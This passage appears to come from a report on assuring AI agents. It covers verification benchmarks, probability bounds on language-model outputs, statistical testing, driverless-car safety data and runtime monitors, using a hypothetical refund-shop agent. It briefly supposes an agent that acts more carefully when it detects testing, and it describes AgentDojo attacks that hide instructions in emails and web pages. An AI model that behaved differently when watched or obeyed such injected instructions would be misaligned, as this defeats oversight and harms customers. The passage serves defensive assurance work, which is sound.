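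A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that breaks the property. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

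The tool α,β-CROWN won in both years. It calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor, adjusts their slopes and then applies branch and bound. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94%. Its results on seven benchmarks show where the difficulties are.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
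| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Images in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

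When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some problems took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. A quarter of the properties were false, so verification can also find faults.

The percentages for image networks should be read with care, because the people who proposed those benchmarks removed images that a simple method could already verify. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems in another benchmark, which was deliberately built from hard cases. The results were worst for the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most weights to plus or minus one. The tools found many images that these networks could misclassify after a small change, but did not prove any of the networks robust around any image.

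Verifying the 138-million-parameter network, seemingly the most impressive success, depended on how little the properties cover. Each property concerns whether the classification of one photograph survives a small perturbation, either a change to a single pixel or a slight change to every input value. When the input barely changes, most neurons stay on or stay off, so few cases are left to split. A proof about one photograph of a dog covers near-copies of that photograph, but not other photographs of the same dog.

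Vision transformers are closer in design to language models, and the tools did worse on them. The proposers had already cut the networks to two or three layers, replaced one standard component with a simpler one, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 1 step out of 255. α,β-CROWN still could not solve 77 of the 200 problems. The networks label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters is nearly a million times larger than these networks.

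Proofs that cover a whole operational domain exist for much smaller networks. One benchmark contains networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that certify the safety of a control system with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds. The property must hold for every state within fixed limits. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property in 6 and disproving it in 6. Such a proof is more useful to a deployer than 18 proofs about individual photographs, because it covers every state within those limits.

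Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way. When the allowed change was 2 steps out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer correct and stable for 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8 steps classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. A deployer who insisted on proofs against the larger changes would have to accept many more ordinary errors.

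### Rounding errors and unsound tools

Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, so even the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A network that satisfies a property by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic can therefore violate it when run on a particular chip.

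Earlier competitions allowed for rounding errors by accepting counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking a property, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the organisers could count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment and required it to break the property exactly. A near miss, within 0.0001, still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Verdicts are repeatable in that environment, but a borderline one could still change on another machine. A deployer would do better to prove a stricter property than the one needed, for instance y ≤ 1.4 instead of 1.5, so that the margin covers any rounding error.

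Verifiers also contain mistakes. The organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN. Most came from an unfinished tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. This kind of error is harmless because anyone can run the counterexample and see that it fails. A false proof is harder to detect. The tool SobolBox reports a property as proved after searching a large sample of inputs, and its developer describes these answers as unsound. On one benchmark it still received credit for nine proofs, one more than each of the two best tools.

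Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so other tools probably would not have exposed any false proofs. On a different benchmark, ACT gave wrong answers for seven of the eight properties that were false. The 200 proofs may be valid, but a deployer should not rely on them without a second check.

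The best remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually. Until then, a safety case that relies on a verifier should include evidence about the verifier, such as its record on problems with hidden counterexamples.

### Bounds on what a language model will write

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless reply on one run and a harmful one on the next. It is therefore useful to know how probable a harmful reply is. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a reply to a given prompt satisfies a property.

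The program starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on this probability. It runs the model once to get the probability of every possible first token. It then repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply, multiplying the token probabilities to track how likely that reply is. When a reply is complete, a checking program judges whether it satisfies the property. If it does, the program adds the reply's probability to the lower bound, and otherwise subtracts it from the upper bound.

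If a program finds one acceptable reply with probability 0.7 and one violating reply with probability 0.2, the remaining 0.1 belongs to replies it has not examined. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.7 and 0.8. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the program needs the fewest model runs to settle every reply above a chosen probability if it always extends the most probable reply first.

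The method was tested on five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to assess the risk that they would leak private email addresses, write insecure code or write toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts that included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable reply was below 0.9. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, the method showed that 281 prompts were risky and 1 was safe, and left 18 undecided. With the same computing budget, a method that built its bounds from randomly drawn replies found 52 risky prompts and left 248 undecided. Insecure code was harder, with 120 to 161 prompts left undecided for each model.

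Wadhwa and colleagues also examined two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the risk in those answers.

These are real guarantees about large language models, which many people had thought infeasible, but they fall far short of what the refund shop needs. The replies were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, about a sentence or a line or two of code, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. The bounds are also wide, averaging 0.684 to 0.908 for Qwen3-4B on toxic text. If the shop tolerates one bad reply in 10,000, it cannot use bounds 22 percentage points apart to show that its agent meets the limit. The method seems most useful today for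 showing that an agent is unacceptable.

Each result also applies only to one prompt, one set of weights and one randomness setting. Extending it to all the prompts customers might write requires sampling, which makes the conclusion statistical. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which the developer has but a shop using the model over the internet may not. Finally, the guarantee depends on how accurate the checking program is. The toxicity results concern text that the Detoxify classifier scores as toxic, which is not quite the same as text that would offend a customer.

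An agent's behaviour depends on tool calls and customers' answers as well as the model's own randomness. Engineers can sometimes avoid analysing the model by proving something about the steps around it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a tool that checks a map of an agent's possible steps. For the shop, it could show whether any path leads to the payment step without a clerk's approval. In 18 workflows, the tool found structural defects in 27% and missing human approval in 55%, and it took less than a second even for maps with 5,000 points. The method only works if the developer sets the steps in advance, but most deployed agents choose their steps as they go.

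### Three assumptions behind every proof

A proof shows that a property holds if certain assumptions do. For a deployed system, these always include three: the specification expresses what people want, the model of the environment matches the real environment, and the system in use is the one in the proof. People have to check these assumptions by means other than mathematical proof.

Specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, a program might be meant to sort every third item in a list and leave the others alone. Its specification might require only that every third item be in order and the others unchanged. A program that replaced every third item with zero would meet this specification, and a verifier would correctly prove that it did. To rule this out, the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

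The sentence classifiers in the competition have the same problem. Their designers wanted to prove that a classifier recognises a question however the user phrases it. They generated rephrasings, converted each into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier checks every point in the box. But a real rephrasing may fall outside the box, and a point inside it that the classifier gets wrong may not correspond to any sentence.

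Language models can write specifications, but not yet reliably enough to use without checking. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark called Planetarium, which tests how well models translate plain English into a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote formally valid text in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the correct meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. A translation that is valid but wrong can be more dangerous than an obvious error, because the verifier accepts it and returns a proof of the wrong statement.

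Newer evidence is harder to interpret. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from 2024 and 2025 could write specifications for 164 small programs. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted all the correct examples and could not prove that it accepted any of ten corrupted ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote passing specifications for 28% of the programs. But the same model could prove all the correct examples for only 30% of the specifications written by human experts, so much of the low score seems to reflect difficulty with the proofs rather than bad specifications. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, which may do much better.

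A proof also assumes that the model of the environment is accurate. One competition benchmark tests whether a network can keep a small drone stable. To make the problem manageable, the benchmark replaces the equations for the drone's motion with another small neural network that imitates them. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, but its stability proofs are about the imitation and carry over to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate. They don't account for wind or a damaged propeller unless someone has included them in the model. The refund agent's environment is even harder to model because it includes people who lie, and no one has equations for their behavior.

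The remaining assumption is that the proof is about the system in use. Engineers often simplify a system until a verifier can handle it. One benchmark on database software uses a single larger network in place of a tree of several networks, because the tools could not easily handle the switch between them. A proof about the replacement does not cover the original. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can also introduce errors after the proof is finished. Updates can too, and if they change the model's weights, a proof about the old weights no longer applies.

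### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that proof be the basis for deploying even very powerful AI systems. Each system would come with a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a certificate, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If harm cannot be ruled out, the certificate may give an upper limit on its probability.

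A proof is attractive because it does not depend on testers thinking of the right case. A very capable system might find actions that no tester imagined, or behave well only during testing. The proposal also puts hidden assumptions in writing, so a regulator can read and dispute them. The verifier can check each plan or piece of code that the AI system produces, instead of analysing billions of weights.

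Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world are at best proofs about rough approximations of it. To prove that a new drug is harmless, for example, researchers would need a model of the human body far beyond current biology. The specification is also hard to write, because nobody has a formula for manipulation or for serious harm to society, and a formula that left out one kind of harm would permit that harm.

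Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on approximations when they design bridges, and allow for error with safety margins. A world model can likewise include more possibilities than really exist. A proof that holds for every wind up to 100 kilometres per hour doesn't depend on predicting tomorrow's wind within that range. This reply works well for systems governed by well-understood physics, such as a robot arm that must stay out of a marked area, but much less well for systems that act through people. A world model broad enough to cover everything a person might do after reading a message would allow almost any outcome, so very little would be provable. The proposal therefore looks promising for limited systems with measurable harms, but unconvincing, at least for now, as a way to approve a general-purpose assistant.

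### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, the work of writing proofs kept formal verification out of most software. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system core with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. After adding one feature, its developers needed about a person-year to verify the system again.

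In Donaldson's experience, the AI models of late 2025 were much better at writing proofs than earlier ones. They suit the task because no one has to trust them. A proof checker, an ordinary program without AI, rejects any proof that contains a mistake. As long as the checker itself works, a model that makes things up wastes time but cannot get a false proof accepted. Models are also becoming good at repairing proofs after the code changes, which matters for software that is updated every week.

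AI can also build verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write a neural network verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, slightly behind α,β-CROWN, and had no recorded wrong answers.

However, the checker cannot establish whether the specification is right. Donaldson argues that reviewing and testing specifications is therefore more important than before, and warns against letting AI write both the specification and the proof without special care. The shop's engineers could now leave the proof about their payment check to a model and spend their time on whether the check enforces the right rule.

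Making proofs easier to produce also does little to make a large neural network easier to verify. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits on automatic verification, since a clever model cannot reduce the number of cases in a problem. The near-term gains are more likely in the conventional software around a model. The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, asks teams in its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

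Donaldson's own project under that call, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Unusually for such a large system, the software has a clear specification, which is to compute the next token exactly as the model's weights define it. A proof could help show that one customer's data never leaks into another's reply. It would not show that the reply is good, because software that faithfully runs a badly behaved model also meets the specification.

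## What testing and field experience can show

The refund shop cannot prove that its agent makes the right decisions, so it has to run the agent on a sample of requests and count the mistakes. How useful that count is depends mainly on how rare the mistakes need to be.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction d of requests, and each request is a separate chance to fail. The probability of handling n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵈ when d is small. The shop wants a trial that an agent this bad would rarely pass. If it accepts a probability a of being fooled, it needs e⁻ⁿᵈ to be no larger than a, which gives

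n = ln(1/a) ÷ d

The confidence level is 1 − a. At 95% confidence ln(1/a) is about 3, and at 99% it is about 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,605 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,957 | 46,052 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Fifty requests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 6%. If the shop tolerates 100 wrong payments per million requests, it needs about 30,000 requests without a wrong payment to show that the system meets that limit. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more requests, whereas a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

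Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes 2,996 trials with no failures, 4,744 with one, or 6,296 with two. The shop has to decide how many trials to run and how many failures to allow before it starts. If it keeps extending a failed trial until the agent passes, a bad agent gets several chances, and the real confidence is below 95%.

An agent that passes a trial at 95% confidence may have much less than a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents on the market fail once in 1,000 requests and the other ten almost never fail. About 50 of the bad agents will pass the trial by luck, along with the ten good ones, so five out of six agents that pass will be bad. The shop's confidence in an agent that passes should therefore depend partly on what it had reason to believe before the trial.

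### Why testing alone rarely reaches one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But it would take billions of hours of testing to show that software meets the limit.

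In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

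Repairing faults during the test doesn't close the gap. Frequent faults show up first, so the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. For a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the repair records of six experimental programs and found that the last fault that had to be removed from each would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and engineers can gain confidence in the repair only by running another long test.

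Engineers who extrapolate from a feasible test can greatly underestimate the risk. Butler and Finelli imagine a system that votes among three versions of a program, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But if the true rate is once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

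How low a failure rate testing can show depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers now allow far more simulated testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to being cited as saying that nobody can show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The refund agent is easier to test in bulk than a flight controller. At one cent per simulated request, 4.6 billion trials would cost $46 million, which a large developer could pay.

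Littlewood and Strigini note that with that many trials, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. If the judging program misses half of the wrong refunds at random, the shop needs twice as many trials, but no number of trials will reveal a kind of mistake that the program always misses.

### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini treat a test as something that updates a prior belief. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for T hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

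T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and it would take a billion such hours to give an even chance of a billion more. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours but need an even chance of a million hours without failure, they must have believed the system was about that reliable before testing began.

A developer's past success gives limited support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it has succeeded in all n past projects and observers knew nothing about it beforehand. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. The assumption is especially weak for a new language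 model built to do things its predecessor could not.

Proof can contribute more when a program is simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. Suppose a proof and a careful review justify 90% confidence that the shop's payment check is perfect, and the check then passes a million trials. A frequent fault would almost certainly have appeared in the trials, and a very rare one would add little risk, so the worst case is a fault that appears about once in a million uses. Even then, by Bayes' rule, the chance of failure on the next use is about 1 in 25 million, compared with about 1 in a million for an observer who started with no knowledge.

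The same argument cannot help with the language model, because everyone already knows that it makes mistakes.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher:

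ln(20) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles, the distance they would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

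Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's figure, but those miles included a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another vehicle died, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the death counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver did nothing wrong. Counting it raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths and does not publish one.

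The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. Its cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate, and in about 180 crashes with any injury, compared with about 1,020 expected. Chance cannot explain gaps this large. Even allowing for luck, the long-run average number of serious crashes over this distance is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 8.

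IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by an American road safety institute, also found a large benefit. It reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. In San Francisco, the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35%, whereas Waymo's own analysis found its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. The studies cover different crashes and periods, and Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The size of the reported benefit depends on such choices. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

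These results show that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than average drivers would have on the same city streets. That average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the cars might have less of an advantage over a sober, attentive driver. The analysis also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, and the cities it covers get little snow.

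The driving record also combines many versions of the software, and each new version starts with no miles. Suppose the latest version has driven 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, so a version only as safe as a human driver would have about a 12% chance of having none.

Crash rates also do not capture dangerous behaviour that does not injure anyone. The Robot Report describes a recall that Waymo announced in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 cases. A driver who does this may go years without hitting a child, but regulators would not wait for a collision before acting.

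Waymo uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide before release whether a new version is safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether its process works. No company has such a record before its first deployment, because producing one requires the cars to share the road with the public.

### A proposal to certify failure rates by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose a certificate that developers could obtain before deployment. First, a public authority fixes the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the system must handle, such as glare on a camera or different wordings of a request. The developer then uses a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if that bound is within the limit. Anyone who can run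 the system can repeat the test without access to its weights.

The tool, RoMA, starts from one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many random variations within the permitted range. For each one, it records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and if they don't, it tries to rescale them so that they do. It then fits the curve and calculates what share of it lies beyond the point where the network would give a wrong answer. RoMA can therefore estimate a failure rate even if none of the variations it tested caused a failure. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for a random set of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

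Researchers compared RoMA with an exact method on aircraft collision networks of 300 neurons. The exact method repeatedly splits the input space, as branch and bound does, until it has computed the exact share of that space that leads to failure. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact results. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and had not finished after a day on slightly larger networks.

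This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate how often common failures occur, but not that it can do so for very rare ones. In another comparison, on language models given text with typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of variations were harmless, when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when about 5% of variations cause a failure, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

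The typing-error scores also often failed the test for a normal distribution, even after rescaling. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is then lost. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs or switching to a related range whose scores are normally distributed, for example by replacing whole words with similar ones instead of altering letters. The guarantee may then hold, but customers will still make typing errors, so a deployer who accepts such a certificate needs separate evidence about the inputs it leaves out.

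### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system, which uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, according to how often the car meets each. They did not test an actual braking network, and the arithmetic suggests that the procedure could not certify one at this limit.

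The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is too low by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a gives

n = ln(1/a) ÷ (2t²)

For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, n is 4.6 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer testing a billion images a second would need 73 years. The number of images is 500 million times what a simple count of clean trials requires, because Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account that failures are rare. With a more practical million images, the margin is about 0.15%, so the upper bound would be at least 1.5 million times the limit, even if every estimate were zero.

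A claim of one in a billion would therefore have to depend on the fitted curve. On a normal curve, one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, while a sample of 10,000 seldom reaches much beyond four. Suppose a few unusual glare patterns, 1 in 100,000 of those permitted, blind the detector. A sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The remaining scores might fit the curve well and give an estimate of one in a billion, even though the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl warn that missing a narrow region of failures could lead to the certification of an unsafe system. Hoeffding's inequality does not protect against this because it accounts for the choice of images, not for errors in the curve.

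The tool also measures failures per image, while the limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if each image were a separate chance of disaster, the limit per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion. In addition, the procedure starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a detector that missed one pedestrian in 100 in perfect conditions could still pass.

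It is still a good idea for an authority to fix the limit and the domain before anyone runs a test, with or without RoMA. For a limit such as 1 in 1,000, the developer could count failures. A system that handled 4,605 randomly chosen cases from the domain without a failure would meet the limit at 99% confidence, with no assumption about the shape of a curve.

### When the trials stop resembling real use

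These calculations all assume that future cases come from the same mixture as the tested ones. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 1 in 100 claims for missing parcels and makes almost no other mistakes. If such claims are 1% of requests, the overall error rate is about 1 in 10,000. If a strike at the delivery company raises their share to 10%, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,000, although the agent hasn't changed. The shop can recalculate the rate if it recorded errors separately for each kind of request, but it can't do so for a kind it never tested. Small differences in how a request is written can matter too. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in wording or format.

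Updates also weaken the evidence. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a 2025 mailing-list exchange in which Strigini defends the RAND calculation and says it assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Retraining a language model can alter its answers to requests unrelated to the intended improvement. Levy and Perl therefore require a new certificate after any material update. A shop that needs 30,000 clean trials should fix the model version in its contract, or the supplier may replace the model before the trials are finished.

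Fraudsters don't choose their messages at random. A wording that defeats the agent might appear once in a billion ordinary requests, but someone who finds it can use it every time and pass it on to others. RoMA's stated scope excludes malicious attacks. The shop can hire people to attack the agent and learn of any weakness they find. If they find none, the shop knows only that those people failed in the time they had, and it can't calculate from that how often future attacks would succeed.

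A more basic problem arises if the agent can tell simulated customers from real ones and behaves more carefully with the simulated ones. Even a billion clean trials then won't show how it treats real customers. The shop can reduce this risk by testing the agent on copies of real requests, with the payment system disconnected in a way the agent can't detect. After deployment, clerks can check a random sample of completed refunds, chosen only after the agent has finished so that it can't predict which decisions they will examine.

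## What runtime monitors catch and what they miss

Testing gives the refund shop an average failure rate but doesn't show which of tomorrow's refunds will be wrong. A runtime monitor can stop some of the wrong ones while the agent works. How many it stops depends on the information it receives, how rare the failures are and what happens after an alarm.

### What different monitors look for

The simplest monitors examine only the input. Machine-learning models tend to do well on data that resemble their training data and badly on data that do not, which researchers call out-of-distribution. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might turn each customer's message into a list of numbers, measure its distance from the nearest messages in the shop's tests, and pass the customer to a clerk if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of ordinary messages. It would probably catch a message in Portuguese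 if the shop had tested only in English.

Such a detector misses changes in the correct answer to a familiar request. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. If the shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, customers will write much the same messages as before, so the detector will raise no alarm while the agent approves late returns. Correct answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so engineers track changes in its inputs and outputs as a rough substitute for counting errors.

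A classifier reads a prompt or a reply and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Engineers train it on labelled examples instead of writing rules, so it can respond to meaning, such as whether a customer is trying to talk the agent into a refund that the policy forbids. But it can miss kinds of harm that the examples left out. *Agentproof* (2026) points out that tools of this sort catch a violation only when the faulty path runs. If the shop forgot to add an approval step for gift cards, nobody may find out until a customer asks for a gift card.

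Rule checkers keep a record of what the agent has done and compare each new action with it. They suit rules about order, such as "refund an order only after a clerk has approved it". In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, this rule is

□ ∀o (refund(o) → ♦ approved(o))

The symbol □ means "at every step", ∀o means "for every order o", the arrow means "requires", and ♦ means "at this step or an earlier one". The checker applies the rule before each action in this short trace:

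| Step | Agent's next action | Orders approved so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 17 | None | Allowed |
| 2 | Record a clerk's approval of order 17 | 17 | Allowed |
| 3 | Refund order 17 | 17 | Allowed |
| 4 | Refund order 18 | 17 | Blocked |

At step 4 the agent had approval only for a different order. A looser rule that required any earlier approval would have let the refund through. Engineers can also set approvals to expire after a day.

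A rule checker needs a log that records the facts its rules depend on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules of this kind to recorded runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. The rules flagged 70% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29% of 123 harmless runs. The logs didn't record approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action, whether or not anyone had approved it. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs, because legitimate customers also transfer money. Even a checker proven correct would raise these false alarms if the log didn't show which actions had been approved.

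Other monitors estimate the chance of a future violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) does this for simulated household agents. It describes each situation by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one situation followed another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, when the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the stove came on next in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%. Combining such probabilities gives the chance that the agent will ever leave the stove unattended for too long. The monitor intervenes when that chance rises above a set level. This works only if the chosen facts include everything that affects the danger, such as whether there is oil in the pan.

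Sensor noise makes prediction harder. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) give the example of an autonomous plane that must keep a minimum distance from vehicles near the runway but can only estimate their positions from its cameras. Their monitor uses the highest risk given by any model in a range that fits the data. If the range includes the true model, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than it would be using the true model alone. This caution leads to more aborted landings.

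### Alarms that stay valid however long they run

Some changes show only across many requests. In an earlier example, the agent made most of its mistakes on claims for missing parcels, which were 1% of requests. Suppose the shop checks every day whether that share has risen, using a test with a 1% false alarm rate. If the share stays the same and the days are independent, the shop has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

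Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe monitors that avoid this problem by betting against the assumption. The monitor starts with an imaginary £1 and stakes all its money on each request. A bet is fair if, whenever the assumption holds, the average payoff is no more than the stake. For the shop, one fair bet multiplies the money by 5 if the request concerns a missing parcel and by 0.95 if it does not. When missing parcels are 1% of requests, the average multiplier is

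0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9905

and it is lower still when they are rarer.

The monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 1/α pounds, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the shop accepts. A result called Ville's inequality guarantees that money which cannot grow on average has at most a probability α of ever multiplying by 1/α. The guarantee covers the whole run, even if it never ends. With α at 1%, the alarm comes at £100. If a delivery strike raises the share of missing parcels to 10%, the first 40 requests will include about four of them, and the money will reach

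5⁴ × 0.95³⁶ ≈ £99

so the shop can expect an alarm after roughly 40 requests.

The guarantee requires the 1% limit to hold for each request, given everything before it. If missing parcels occur in clusters, the monitor may raise an alarm even when the yearly share is below 1%. It also responds only to the changes it bets on, and Kurečka and colleagues show that a monitor can miss a systematic change if its bets use the wrong features of the data. An alarm means that the shop's test results may no longer apply, but it does not identify any wrong refund.

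### Where to set the alarm threshold

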